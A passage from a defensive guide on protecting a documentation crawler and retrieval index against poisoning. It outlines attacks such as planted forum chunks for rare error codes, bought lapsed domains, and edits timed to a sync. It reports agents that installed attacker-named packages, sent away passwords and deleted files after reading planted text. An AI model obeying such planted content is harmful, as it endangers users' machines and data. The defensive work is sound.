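| 4 | Upgrade guide, 0.81 | A different error code, 0.45 |
| 5 | Installation FAQ, 0.80 | Logging guide, 0.44 |

Before the attack, the fifth-best chunk scored 0.79 for the installation question and 0.42 for the error code question. A clumsy planted chunk that scored 0.50 would miss the top five for the first question but rank third for the second.

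The model also has less to compare the false answer with. In the first column, four genuine chunks describe how to install the product. In the second, only the manual and the release notes mention the error, and the release notes may only list it as fixed in a new version.

Chen and colleagues measured this effect by adding correct documents to the biomedical index. With one correct document, the model gave the attacker's answer in 78.3% of the trials in which the retriever returned the planted document. With five, that rate fell to 63.0%, and the retriever also returned the planted document less often. Their index always contained at least one correct document, so these figures don't cover an error code that the manual never explains. The attack would probably succeed more often for such a code, because no chunk would contradict the planted one.

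A model's prior knowledge can also protect it because, as Mu and colleagues note, a planted text has to override that knowledge. In one failed attack, Zou and colleagues planted a text claiming that chemists had renamed the acetate ion, but GPT-3.5 still gave the correct name. The acetate ion probably appears many times in a model's training data, while error 4172 may not appear at all.

Defences that combine several passages have the same difficulty. Four correct passages can outweigh one false one, but if only the manual and the planted chunk cover a topic, they tie unless the system gives the manual more weight.

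An attack on a rare question affects few people, but it is harder to notice. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that their planted texts did not target, the texts changed none of the answers. An operator who regularly runs a standard set of test questions would probably see no difference unless the set included the targeted error code.

### Consequences for different assistants

A planted chunk that succeeds in changing an answer can do very different amounts of harm, depending on what the assistant is for.

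If the assistant only answers questions, a false answer does harm only when someone acts on it. The user might waste an afternoon on a setting that does not exist, or turn off a security check because the answer recommends it. A citation gives the user a chance to notice that the advice comes from a forum, but it helps less if the attacker planted the text by editing an official page.

An attacker can make a coding assistant answer with the name of a malicious package or a command to run. A developer may accept it with one click, and an agent allowed to install software may not ask first. In Mickey Shmueli's and Alon Hertz's tests, the agents installed or recorded packages because documentation named them. The attacker gains more from such an answer than from ordinary misinformation because the package can run code on the developer's machine.

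A planted chunk can make a customer-support assistant send people to an impostor site. The chunk might say that customers must renew their licences at an address that resembles the company's own, where a fake login page collects their passwords. None of the four studies tested this attack, but GPT-5 cited Chen and colleagues' invented news site alongside established sources. A company can reduce the risk by checking answers outside the model and removing links to any host not on an approved list. This check is simple because a support assistant needs to link to only a few hosts.

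An assistant with tools can cause harm before anyone reads its answer. Zou and colleagues tested an agent that could search the index several times before answering. It gave the attacker's answer to 72% of the NQ questions, 58% of the HotpotQA questions and 52% of the MS-MARCO questions. These rates were lower than the ordinary system's, possibly because the agent wrote its own search queries, which would match the copied questions less closely. The agent could only search and finish, so the test does not show how often planted text leads to a harmful action. In the ContextCrush demonstration, however, a coding assistant sent away passwords and deleted files.

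A false fact can also trigger an action without containing any instruction. For example, an attacker might plant a forum post saying that a company refunds any order under $500 without a receipt. A support assistant that can issue refunds could follow this supposed policy and pay the attacker. The refund tool itself should therefore enforce refund rules that the company keeps outside the crawled index.

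## Re-crawling, changed ownership and removal

A team approves a site for crawling after reviewing that day's pages, but each sync fetches whatever is at those URLs when it runs. Suppose the team in the example approves the third-party blog in January after reading a careful tutorial. If the blogger rewrites the tutorial in June, or sells the blog to someone who does, the next sync collects the new text under the January approval.

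Agent skills, which are shared packages of instructions for AI agents, have a similar weakness. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found that 2.9% of skills on the sharing site clawhub.ai rely on unverifiable content from remote addresses. Even if a reviewer finds nothing wrong with such a skill, an attacker can change the remote content afterwards.

### Buying a lapsed domain

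*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measures the cost of the attack NIST describes, in which someone buys expired domains on a training dataset's list of addresses. Most of the lists it covers pair an image's address with a caption.

In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the list, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. To test whether so few images matter, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it. The model then misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials. They found no signs of real attacks of this kind on the two datasets they checked.

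This attack also works against a crawled index, and it gives the buyer more control. The buyer of the blogger's domain controls all the text and links on the blog, whereas the buyer of an image domain cannot change the captions. The crawler also returns at every sync, so the buyer can keep changing the text. But an attacker who wants to influence one company's assistant has to wait until one of the few domains the company crawls becomes available.

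The security company Infoblox counted an average of 50,400 re-registrations of expired domains a day under generic endings such as .com in the first half of 2026, nearly a fifth of all new registrations under those endings. Many buyers are investors who hope to resell the domains, but *Cyber criminals spend USD $7 million on expired domains* (Tarre, 2026) reports that one criminal group bought more than 10,000 of them.

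In one of Infoblox's cases, major media sites still embedded URLs on a marketing service's expired domain. The URLs returned nothing for years, until a criminal group bought the domain in February 2026 and began sending the sites' visitors to malware. A company that crawls its documentation could likewise overlook a dead link until someone buys the link's domain.

Technical sites have had this problem too. When the domain of Groklaw, a site about legal disputes over software, changed owners, Jonathan Corbet of the Linux news site LWN wrote that it was time to replace all of LWN's links to Groklaw with links to archived copies.

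### Other names that a stranger can claim

Figures for product documentation are hard to find, but researchers have counted dead links in similar collections. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) found that about a quarter of 6,661 links to research software did not work. Of 191 domains behind failing links, only two were known to have expired, while 44 had current registrations and 145 returned no usable record.

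A stranger can sometimes take over a link without buying a domain. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 1,379 dead links in four directories of servers for the Model Context Protocol, the standard that Context7 uses. Of these, 212 (15%) led to GitHub account names that anyone could register, because GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days. If the company has approved a GitHub account by name, the approval also covers whoever registers that name next.

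Some links point to a domain that nobody has ever registered, usually because of a mistake in the address. *Exploiting Mistyped URLs* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a study that found active links to more than 572,000 such .com domains, each available for less than $20.

A stranger can also claim an abandoned subdomain, as in the CDC case. *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN* (2024) examined 89 million subdomains of the one million most popular sites and found more than 1,000 with leftover DNS records that could allow a takeover through a content delivery network, a service that distributes copies of a site from many locations. Rechecking who owns the domain would not reveal such a takeover, because the owner has not changed.

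### Detecting a change of owner

Many systems check domain ownership only at set-up. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Heidemann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Maven Central, a registry of Java packages. Whoever proves control of example.com can publish packages under the name `com.example`, so the buyer of an expired domain could release malicious versions of the old owner's packages. The Python registry PyPI now checks for expired domains, according to The Hacker News' *PyPI Blocks 1,800 Expired-Domain Emails to Prevent Account Takeovers* (2025).

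*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) proposes that websites block outside resources whose domains were registered after a set date. The operator of an index could adapt this by recording each outside domain's creation date at approval and looking it up again before every sync. A later date would mean that the domain had lapsed and someone had registered it again, so the crawler should skip it until a person has looked at the site.

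Checking a domain's creation date would catch a domain that a blogger forgot to renew, but not one the blogger sold, because Infoblox explains that a domain that changes hands before deletion normally keeps its creation date. Many country registries do not publish creation dates. The check would also miss abandoned subdomains and reused GitHub names.

### Editing a page just before a sync

Carlini and colleagues also described an attack that does not require lasting control of a page. English Wikipedia publishes a copy of all its articles twice a month, and its software copies them in a predictable order. The researchers could predict when it would copy a given article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could add a false statement just beforehand, and the copy would keep it even if an editor soon removed it from the live article.

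Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, the figure that Zou and colleagues cite in support of PoisonedRAG. The estimate ignores Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users, which would reduce the share. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves.

This attack carries over to an index only in part, because the next sync should replace the planted version. Suppose a false forum post stays up for *v* hours and the crawler syncs every *T* hours, where *v* is less than *T*. If the attacker posts at a random time, the chance that a sync collects the post is *v*/*T*. Once in the index, the post stays there for *T* hours, until the next sync. Its average time in the index is therefore

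(v / T) × T = v

With weekly syncs, a post that moderators remove after two hours has a 2/168 chance, or about 1.2%, of entering the index. But an attacker who knows that the sync starts at 2 a.m. on Sunday can post at 1 a.m. and keep the false statement in the index for a week. Daily syncs would reduce that time to a day, and starting each sync at a random time would make the attack harder to plan.

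Another defence is to delay indexing new text until moderators have had time to remove bad posts. Carlini and colleagues estimated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad Wikipedia edits caught from 50% to 90%. A product forum probably has fewer moderators and might need a longer delay. The operator could apply the delay only to pages where outsiders can post, so that corrections to the official manual reach users immediately.

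### How a sync detects changes and deletions

AWS does not explain how its older Bedrock crawler recognizes changed pages. A common method is to store a hash of each page's text, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text does. The software can then sort pages into three groups:

```
new     = URLs found now but not at the last sync
changed = URLs found both times, with different hashes
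missing = URLs found at the last sync but not now
```

A changed hash does not show whether the change is harmful. Carlini and colleagues recommend rejecting images whose hashes no longer match, but this also rejects many images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million had matching hashes. Rejecting every changed page would be even less practical for documentation, since the purpose of a sync is to collect changes.

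Deletions are harder to detect because a page can be missing for other reasons:

| What happens during the sync | Has the owner deleted the page? |
|---|---|
| The server returns "not found" | Probably |
| The server returns an error or does not respond | Probably not |
| No crawled page links to it any more | Unknown |
| robots.txt now blocks it | Unknown |
| The crawl reaches its page limit first | Unknown |
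| An error message arrives with a success code | Probably, but the crawler may treat it as a changed page |

If the crawler deletes missing pages too readily, a brief outage could remove the manual's explanation of an error code from the index and leave a planted forum thread as the only relevant text. AWS's crawler instead "will err on the side of preserving old content" when it cannot tell whether a page is gone, so a false post may stay in the index after moderators delete it from the forum. AWS does not explain when this happens or how long the old content can stay.

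Planted text can stay in the index after it is removed from the site for other reasons. A sync that fails at AWS's page limit presumably leaves the old text in place. Cloudflare's crawler relies on sitemap dates, so it might miss a deletion if the forum software does not update the thread's date.

An operator can test whether deleted content leaves the index by posting a harmless phrase in two forum threads and running a sync. The operator then deletes one whole thread, deletes only the post containing the phrase from the other, runs another sync and searches the index for the phrase.

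### How long injections stay online

Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages on which they had found prompt injections in October 2025. They used the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages over time:

| Time before October 2025 | Archived copies found | Copies that already contained an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
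| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

Many of these injections were therefore old, but the figures do not show how long a typical one lasts, because the October sample was much more likely to include an injection that stayed up for years than one that a moderator removed after two days. Site owners had also placed most of the injections themselves and had little reason to remove them.

A later check, in January 2026, showed that about 34% of the injections in ordinary HTML elements were no longer on their pages, for example because a listing had closed or the owner had changed the content. An index last synced in October would still have contained any of these injections that it had collected.

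### Tracing a wrong answer

After a user reports a false answer, the operator has to find out which text caused it. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, describe a method that can often identify the exact phrase. It requires a log of each question, the chunks in the prompt, the full prompt and the answer. The software removes parts of the logged prompt and runs the model again to see whether the false answer disappears:

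1. It first removes the text that matches the false answer from the highest-ranked chunk containing it.
2. If the false answer remains, it removes up to five chunks, one at a time, and selects the one whose removal weakens the answer most.
3. It repeats the process with sentences and then phrases within that chunk.
4. It shortens the selected phrase as far as possible.

In one example, a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, although one of its three chunks gives the correct answer, Canberra. The method finds the chunk with the false claim and then narrows the cause to a few words. It needs no access to the model's internal workings.

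Cui and Liu tested five poisoning attacks on six models. They measured the overlap between the marked text and the planted text with an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Average scores for the five attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO. On the four open-weight models, the method beat adapted versions of three older methods against every attack. The older methods scored between 0.25 and 0.82.

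These scores cover only cases where the model's answer matched a planted claim. On MS-MARCO, between 25% and 48% of the answers from five of the six models matched no planted claim. The sixth, GPT-5 mini, declined to answer at least 88% of the questions, so there were few cases to trace.

The method also relies partly on finding the false answer word for word in a chunk, and it may do worse when a planted text only implies the answer. It cannot distinguish an attack from an honest mistake in the manual, so a person still has to read the passage.

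### Removing planted text and restoring the index

Deleting only the phrase that caused the answer would leave the rest of the attacker's text in the index, and the next sync could bring the phrase back. A fuller clean-up would have these steps:

1. Pause all syncs and save a copy of the index and logs, so that a new crawl does not overwrite the evidence.
2. Block the page or host in the crawler's settings.
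3. Find every chunk from the page, then check other pages by the same author or on the same host. Search for copies of the text elsewhere too.
4. Delete those chunks from the vector index, any separate keyword index and the store of crawled pages.
5. Clear saved answers and search results. If coding agents used the index, check their project files as well, since agents in Mickey Shmueli's test copied a false requirement into CLAUDE.md.
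6. Ask the original question again in several wordings. Deleting one planted chunk can let another into the top *k*.

RAGForensics, one of the older methods that Cui and Liu tested, automates part of the last step. It asks a language model to identify poisoned chunks among the search results, removes them and searches again until the model finds no more.

Removing a source from the crawler's settings may not remove its chunks. AWS deletes the vectors by default when a customer deletes a data source, but the customer can choose to keep them.

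The team can do this work quickly only if the crawler recorded enough information when it fetched each page:

| Record | Use after an incident |
|---|---|
| Requested URL and final URL after redirects | Find all text that came from a hostile site |
| Page that contained the link | Find out how the crawler reached the site |
| Time of each fetch and hash of the text | Find out when the false version entered the index |
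| Saved copy of each version | Examine the text after the attacker changes or deletes it |
| Author's name, where the page gives one | Find the attacker's other posts |
| ID of each chunk made from the page | Delete the chunks and find the answers that used them |

The chunk IDs also let the company warn affected users, provided it logged which chunks each answer used and who received it.

If planted text has spread widely, restoring an earlier copy of the index may be easier than deleting individual chunks. Suppose the company saves a copy every Sunday, a false thread enters the index on March 4, 2026, and a customer reports it on April 20. The last clean copy is from March 1, so restoring it would also bring back seven-week-old documentation. The team would need to block the thread and run a new sync before reopening the assistant. It should also check the restored index for pages the company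 deleted in those seven weeks, such as one that exposed private information.

A page may be harmless when it is first crawled and become harmful later, so the date of the first crawl is not enough to choose a clean copy. If the team has no record of when the text changed, it may have to build a new index from sources it has rechecked.

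## A crawl policy for a documentation site, worked through

Suppose the team at example.com wants its assistant to use the current documentation and the best of the outside pages that the documentation links to. These sources can enter the index in different ways:

- The crawler fetches everything under `https://docs.example.com/product/` and picks up changes at each sync.
- Staff choose useful forum threads, and copies of those threads go into a separate index.
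- The partner's PDF and the blogger's tutorial enter as reviewed copies, with their owners' permission.
- The README files in the code repository also enter as reviewed copies, taken from numbered releases.
- The archive stays out, so that instructions for old versions don't compete with current ones. Acme's help pages and the plugin's page stay out too.

The crawler then has one host and one path to deal with, and a new link on a page cannot add another.

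### The complete URL check

A team that runs its own crawler can put every check in one place and send all requests through it. In this pseudocode, a failed `require` ends the fetch and logs the reason.

```
allowed = {"docs.example.com": ["product"]}

function check_url(text):
    url = parse(text)            # the HTTP client's own parser
    require url.scheme == "https" and url.port == 443
    require url has no user name or password
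    host = lowercase(url.host)
    require host in allowed      # exact match
    parts = split url.path at "/" and decode each part once
    require no part contains "/", "\" or "%"
    resolve "." and ".." in parts
    require parts[0] in allowed[host]
    return host, "https://" + host + "/" + encode_and_join(parts)

function fetch(text):
    deadline = now + 30 seconds
    repeat up to 6 times:        # one request and five redirects
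        host, url = check_url(text)
        addresses = resolve(host)
        require every address in addresses is public
        reply = get(url, connect_to = addresses[0],
                    follow_redirects = no, deadline)
        if reply is a redirect:
            text = join(url, reply.location)
        else:
            require reply.status == 200
            return url, read(reply, at most 10 MB, deadline)
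    fail
```

The check compares whole path segments, so `/product/install/` matches the segment `product` and passes, while `/product-beta/` fails. Decoding each segment prevents an attacker from disguising `..` as `%2e%2e`. The function also drops the query string, the part of a URL after a question mark, which removes most filter pages and many open redirects. If a site needs query strings to show its pages, the team has to list the ones it permits.

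Include Security's *Mitigating SSRF in 2023* (2023) explains that if a program checks a URL with one library and requests it with another, the two may parse different hosts from it. It also recommends checking the IP address just before connecting to it, as `connect_to` does here. The client must still compare the site's certificate with the name docs.example.com.

OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) recommends listing permitted schemes, ports and destinations, and warns against relying on a list of forbidden ones. The function therefore allows only listed hosts and paths. It also tests for public IP addresses to defend against DNS rebinding. OWASP advises turning redirects off, but documentation pages move too often for that, so the function follows up to five redirects and repeats every test on each new URL.

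A linked PDF goes through `fetch` like any page, so `fetch` rejects the partner's guide because of its host. It would also reject the site's robots.txt and sitemap, because they are outside `/product/`. The crawler needs a second allowlist for these two files and should not index their text.

### Limits and the crawler's network

Suppose the product documentation has 1,200 pages. The team could set these limits:

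| Limit | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 4 hops | The reference page for a single function is four hops from the product page |
| Pages | 1,500 | Leaves room for 300 new pages |
| Size | 10 MB per file | Large enough for the company's PDF manuals |
| Time | 1 hour per sync | At 50 pages a minute, 1,200 pages take 24 minutes |

When a crawl reaches one of these limits, somebody should find out why before raising it. Elastic's *App Search web crawler configuration* gives the same advice and calls raising the limits "a last resort". Elastic's crawler abandons any URLs left in the queue when time runs out. After such a crawl, the indexing software should keep the pages the crawler did not reach instead of treating them as deleted.

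The URL check covers only requests that go through it. A headless browser also loads scripts, frames and images by itself, and Include Security warns that external programs like this can bypass a safe library. The team therefore also needs to restrict requests at the network level. Include Security prefers a proxy that all outgoing requests must pass through, such as Smokescreen, an open-source program from Stripe. By default, Smokescreen refuses connections to internal addresses, and an administrator can also give each client its own list of permitted domains. A firewall then blocks any outgoing request that doesn't go through the proxy.

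The crawler should run on a machine with no other services, because a network firewall can't easily protect programs on the same machine as the crawler. Some companies give internal machines public addresses and rely on a firewall to block outsiders. Those addresses would pass the test in `fetch`, so the crawler should sit outside that firewall, in a separate network that blocks internal traffic by default.

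### Before and after in Amazon Bedrock

A customer of a managed crawler cannot insert this function and has to get as close to it as the settings allow. The guide to the newer Bedrock crawler from AWS happens to use docs.example.com in its sample configuration, which makes a convenient "before". The table compares it with the settings for this policy:

| Setting | Before: AWS's sample | After: this policy |
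|---|---|---|
| `seedUrls` | `https://docs.example.com` | `https://docs.example.com/product/` |
| `syncScope` | `SUB_DOMAINS` | `PATH_SPECIFIC` |
| `crawlDepth` | 3 | 4 |
| `crawlAttachments` | true | false |
| `inclusionPatterns` | not set | `^https://docs\.example\.com/product/.*` |
| `exclusionPatterns` | `https://docs.example.com/private/.*` | not set |
| `maxFileSizeInMegaBytes` | not set | 10 |
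| `vpcConfiguration` | included | left out |

Both versions crawl without a login, follow up to 100 links per page and fetch up to 50 URLs a minute.

The `vpcConfiguration` block in the sample lets the crawler reach the customer's private network. AWS says to leave it out for public sites, but someone who copies the sample may not notice. The new size limit replaces the 500 MB default. Because attachments are off, the team uploads the company's PDF manuals separately.

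The inclusion pattern repeats the scope rule as a second check. Its backslashes escape the dots, which would otherwise match any character. Without them, the pattern would also accept `https://docs-example.com/product/`, on a domain that anyone could register. In a JSON configuration file, each backslash must be doubled.

The next table shows how both configurations handle the example site's links. We assume that the site's front page links to the product page, which puts the function's reference page five hops from the sample's seed. The sample's result for the PDF is uncertain because AWS does not explain whether the scope rule applies to attachments. The last column adds the copies that staff have reviewed.

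| Linked page | Useful | AWS's sample | New settings | New settings and reviewed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation guide | yes | in | in | in |
| Reference page for one function | yes | out | in | in |
| Archive of old versions | yes | in | out | out |
| Forum thread | yes | in | out | copy |
| Acme's help page | no | in | out | out |
| Partner's PDF | yes | unclear | out | copy |
| Code repository's front page | yes | out | out | copy |
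| Blogger's tutorial | yes | out | out | copy |
| Plugin's page | no | out | out | out |
| **Pages admitted** | | 4 or 5 | 2 | 6 |
| **Useful pages lost** | | 4 or 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Pages outsiders can change at the next sync** | | 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 |

The new settings alone lose more useful pages than the sample does. The copies recover four of the five, but someone has to make and update them. The forum row also represents more than one page, since the sample could collect every thread within its depth limit.

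A team that switches to another crawler should rewrite its filters instead of copying them, because matching rules differ. In Zendesk's web crawler, a single asterisk matches only up to the next slash, and `https://example.com/solutions` matches one page, while adding a trailing slash makes it match everything below that address. Matching is also case-sensitive, so if a web server ignores case, a link to `/PRIVATE/` might get past a filter that excludes `/private/`. Firecrawl matches patterns against only the path by default, so a pattern that names a host needs the `regexOnFullURL` setting.

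### A dry run before the first sync

A dry run follows links without adding anything to the index, so mistakes in the settings don't affect it. Adobe's *Discover website content* describes a dry run called Discovery Mode, in a program that fills knowledge bases for Acrobat. Discovery Mode logs the URLs it crawls, the pages it processes and any errors, and uploads nothing. It is on by default, so a user has to choose to upload.

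The dry run needs the same limits as the real crawl. According to Adobe's *Crawl a website*, the program stops after five pages by default. The first five pages of the example site might not include any forum links. The program also accepts only HTTPS addresses and rejects local ones, as `fetch` does.

AWS doesn't describe a dry run for Bedrock, but a customer can get much the same result by syncing into a temporary knowledge base that no assistant uses and examining its contents. Reviewers can sort the crawled pages by host and look for any host other than docs.example.com. They should also check that the expected pages are there, including the reference page that AWS's sample misses.

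The team can automate part of this for later syncs. A script could stop the sync if a new host appears, the page count changes by more than 20%, or a known page is missing. A busy release might trigger the page-count check, and someone would then spend a few minutes confirming that the new pages are real.

### Keeping only the body of the article

If the company later allows comments under its documentation pages, the URL check will not keep them out of the index, because they are at approved addresses. The indexing software can exclude the comments with a CSS selector, a short expression that picks out part of a page's HTML.

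Cloudflare added CSS content selectors to AI Search in April 2026 (*Website Source CSS content selectors for precise content extraction in AI Search*, 2026). An operator pairs a URL pattern with a selector, and the crawler keeps only the matching elements and their contents. Cloudflare's *Content selectors* suggests `main .content` for documentation sites. Without a selector, the crawler removes the page's header and footer but would normally keep the comments.

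The operator has to check the site's HTML first, because the selector keeps any comments inside the `.content` element, along with any hidden text in the article. Only the first matching pattern applies, so a general pattern at the top of the list can override a stricter one below it. Saving a change starts a sync immediately, so there is no time for a dry run on the live index.

A selector could also keep only the accepted answer in each forum thread. But on many forums the asker chooses the accepted answer, so an attacker with two accounts could post a question, answer it falsely and accept that answer. It would be safer to keep only answers with a mark that only staff can add.

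### Holding new and changed pages for review

The safest order is to save a fetched page, compare it with the approved version, show a reviewer the difference and index it after approval. The reviewer should see the extracted text instead of the live page, since the crawler may have received text that visitors cannot see. The software must then index the saved copy, because the owner could change the page between approval and a second fetch.

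Some knowledge-base products already hold pages in staging before publishing them. Zammo's *Understanding Status Indicators and Actions in the Index Status Modal* describes separate "In Staging" and "Published" tabs.

Review time depends on the source. If 40 documentation pages change in a week and each comparison takes two minutes, review takes 80 minutes. If 600 forum threads change, it takes 20 hours, so the policy includes only threads that staff have chosen.

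The company's own documentation may not need a second full review, because a maintainer has already approved each change. The team could hold for second review only the changes that add an install command, a link to a new host or advice to turn off a security feature. A false explanation of error 4172 would pass this filter, so the maintainer would still have to catch it.

A correction to dangerous advice should not wait until Monday for a reviewer, so staff need a way to approve urgent changes immediately. Forum post deletions can take effect without review, because removing a post rarely does much harm.

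### What to store with each chunk

Each chunk should carry a record of its source. For a page of the manual, it might look like this:

```
{
  "chunk_id": "install-0007",
  "source_type": "official",
  "requested_url": "https://docs.example.com/product/install/",
  "final_url": "https://docs.example.com/product/install/",
  "fetched_at": "2026-12-01T02:14:09Z",
  "page_sha256": "(hash of the saved page)",
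  "approved_by": "docs-release-6.2"
}
```

The hash ties the chunk to the version that somebody approved, and the other fields speed up later clean-up. When a user asks a question, the retriever can use the source type to rank or exclude chunks.

*TriShieldRAG* does this with a trust score:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Each part ranges from 0 to 1, and the system drops documents that score below 0.35. Provenance is 1 for a source on an approved list and 0.5 for an unknown one. In the experiments, it was 0.1 for sources labelled as poisoned, but a real crawler would not have that label. A forum post from an unknown source gets 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 for provenance. With a relevance of 0.7, its total reaches 0.365 and it stays in, even if no other document agrees with it. An approved source scores at least 0.45, so the filter never drops its pages, even if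 they contain false statements.

The team also needs a log of each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, lists three things to record: the documents retrieved, the text from each that reached the model, and the citations the model produced. It found that AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all return sources with their answers, but none provides cryptographic proof of where the documents in an index came from. Operators who want to detect tampering have to keep their own hashes, preferably where people who can edit the index cannot access them.

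### CleanBase

Reviewers will miss some planted text, and an automatic detector can look for it in the finished index. *CleanBase*, published in May 2026, relies on a habit of attackers, who often plant several similar documents so that they fill the search results for one question. The method has three steps:

1. An embedding model converts each document into a vector. The software links two documents if either is among the ten most similar to the other.
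2. It samples half of these links and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarity scores. It keeps only links with scores above μ + 2.5σ.
3. It flags every group of at least three documents in which each pair still has a link.

Jin, Wang and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on six collections of about 5,000 to 5.4 million documents. It wrongly flagged an average of about 1.9% of genuine documents. The table gives averages for some of the attacks, including two that they designed to evade detection:

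| Attack | Planted documents missed | Attack success without CleanBase | With CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions (combined attack) | 0.0% | 77.3% | 5.7% |
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 5.7% | 52.7% | 8.3% |
| PoisonedRAG, full access to the retriever | 34.2% | 58.3% | 29.5% |
| PoisonedRAG, reworded to look less alike | 20.3% | 46.8% | 20.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, optimized against CleanBase | 96.1% | 38.7% | 37.3% |

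These results are much better than those of two detectors that examine each document separately. PromptGuard wrongly flagged 27.9% of genuine documents. DataSentinel wrongly flagged only 0.4%, but missed 98.4% of the documents that PoisonedRAG produced without access to the retriever.

CleanBase looks for groups of at least three similar documents, so it cannot catch an attacker who plants only one or two for the same question or set of questions. In one test, planting two documents instead of five reduced PoisonedRAG's success from 42% to 29%, so evading CleanBase makes that attack less effective. But MIRAGE and ToxicRAG need only one document per question, and so does someone who posts a single thread about a rare error code.

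Suppose an index holds 5,000 chunks, five of them planted. At its average error rates against PoisonedRAG attacks made without access to the retriever, CleanBase would flag about 95 genuine chunks and nearly all five planted ones. A person could read those 100 or so chunks in an afternoon, but deleting them automatically would remove mostly good text.

Documentation would probably cause more false alarms than these collections did. Installation guides for versions 4, 5 and 6 may be nearly identical, and reference pages for errors 4171, 4172 and 4173 may share a template. Jin and colleagues argue that losing a few genuine documents does little harm because others repeat the same information. Error pages are an exception because each contains a different fact.

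Tests of two other detectors support this concern. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that looks for a group of suspiciously similar results among those retrieved for each question. With the filter, the PoisonedRAG attack's average success rate on three datasets was 0.8% to 8.0% when the attacker had no access to the retriever, and 5.7% to 16.2% with full access. But when they added reworded copies of correct passages to an index with no attack, the filter removed many of them, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) reports that another clustering filter, RAGDefender, removed up to about 79.5% of benign documents when there was no attack.

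The team could therefore run CleanBase on the community index, where similar versions of the same page are less common, and send whatever it flags to a reviewer.

### Separate indexes for official and community pages

*Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes an assistant with separate indexes for official websites, curated answers and community posts. The assistant searches the official index first and moves to the next one only if it finds no confident match. It labels each part of its answer, for example as "Official" or "Community".

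On the example site, this could stop the attack on error 4172, in which the planted chunk outranked the manual's page by 0.82 to 0.78. If the assistant accepts any official match above 0.70, it uses the manual and never searches the forum.

The protection disappears if the manual does not cover the error. The best official match might be a page about a different error, scoring 0.45, so the assistant would search the forum and find the planted chunk. For such questions, the team could have the assistant link to the thread without repeating its advice. The user would then see the replies and the date, but would have to read more.

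A high similarity score does not guarantee that a page answers the question. A release note might pass the threshold because it mentions error 4172 without explaining it, and the assistant would miss a correct explanation on the forum. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the same trade-off on a larger scale, where a curated collection lets a service trust its sources but cannot cover every question.

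The pages need to be searched separately as well as stored separately. In the Cloudflare setup that InfoQ describes, the assistant can search everything together. Zendesk supports separate searches. Its *Using a web crawler to index external content* describes running several crawlers and keeping their content searchable by source.

### Limits on the assistant's tools

An assistant that only answers questions about the product needs no tool except search. If the company wants it to open support tickets or change account settings, the source labels can help decide when to allow this. For example, the software could turn off every tool that changes something as soon as a community chunk enters the conversation:

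```
if any chunk in the conversation has source_type "community":
    allow search only
else:
    allow search and ticket creation
always ask the user before changing an account
```

The program that runs the tools has to enforce this rule, because planted text might cause the model to ignore a rule in its prompt. The rule should apply for the rest of the conversation, since the planted text is still there when the user asks the next question. This would sometimes inconvenience users, for instance when someone reads a harmless forum answer and then wants to open a ticket.

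A coding assistant needs limits on installing packages and sending data. The company can set these limits for its own staff, for example by allowing only packages on an approved list. It cannot set them for customers whose coding agents read the documentation, so it also has to keep the install commands in the documentation correct.

### Crawling or pulling from the source repository

Many companies write their documentation as files in a repository and build the website from them. The team could send those files to the index whenever a maintainer merges a change, instead of crawling the finished site.

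This removes several problems. The software follows no links, so planted links, tarpits and redirects have no effect. A deleted file is a clear sign that the page is gone. Each chunk can carry the identifier of the change that produced it, which makes it easy to find the author and the maintainer who approved the change.

The raw files may contain drafts and hidden comments, and may lack text that the build process adds, such as reference pages generated from code. It is usually better to build the site as if to publish it, then index the output before it goes to the web server. The team still needs a selector to remove menus and other page elements that aren't content.

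Cloudflare lets customers upload files instead of connecting a website. AWS suggests its connector for Amazon S3, a file-storage service, when a site's JavaScript menus prevent crawling and the content is available as files. The S3 connector also supports permissions for individual documents.

Pulling from the repository is the better choice for documentation the company builds itself, provided someone can maintain the build step. The crawler is still useful for a site whose files the team cannot get, such as a supplier's documentation. Neither method prevents a maintainer from approving a harmful edit.

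### Controls, costs and remaining risks

| Control | Attack it stops | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact list of hosts and paths | Links to an attacker's pages or files | Staff add useful outside pages by hand | False text on approved pages |
| Address check on every request | Redirects and DNS tricks that lead to internal machines | Custom code, or a product that includes it | Requests that bypass the check |
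| Separate crawler network | Access to internal services | A proxy and firewall rules to maintain | False text on public pages |
| Limits on depth, pages, size and time | Tarpits and oversized files | Real pages may be cut off | A few well-placed pages |
| Dry run | Unwanted hosts that a wrong setting lets in | A delay before each change of settings | Pages that change after the test |
| Selector for the article body | Planted comments and sidebars | Updates when the site's design changes | Text inside the article |
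| Review before indexing | New and rewritten pages with false text | Staff time and slower updates | Plausible errors that a reviewer misses |
| Source, time and hash for each chunk | None directly, but it supports filtering and clean-up | Storage and some programming | False text from a trusted source |
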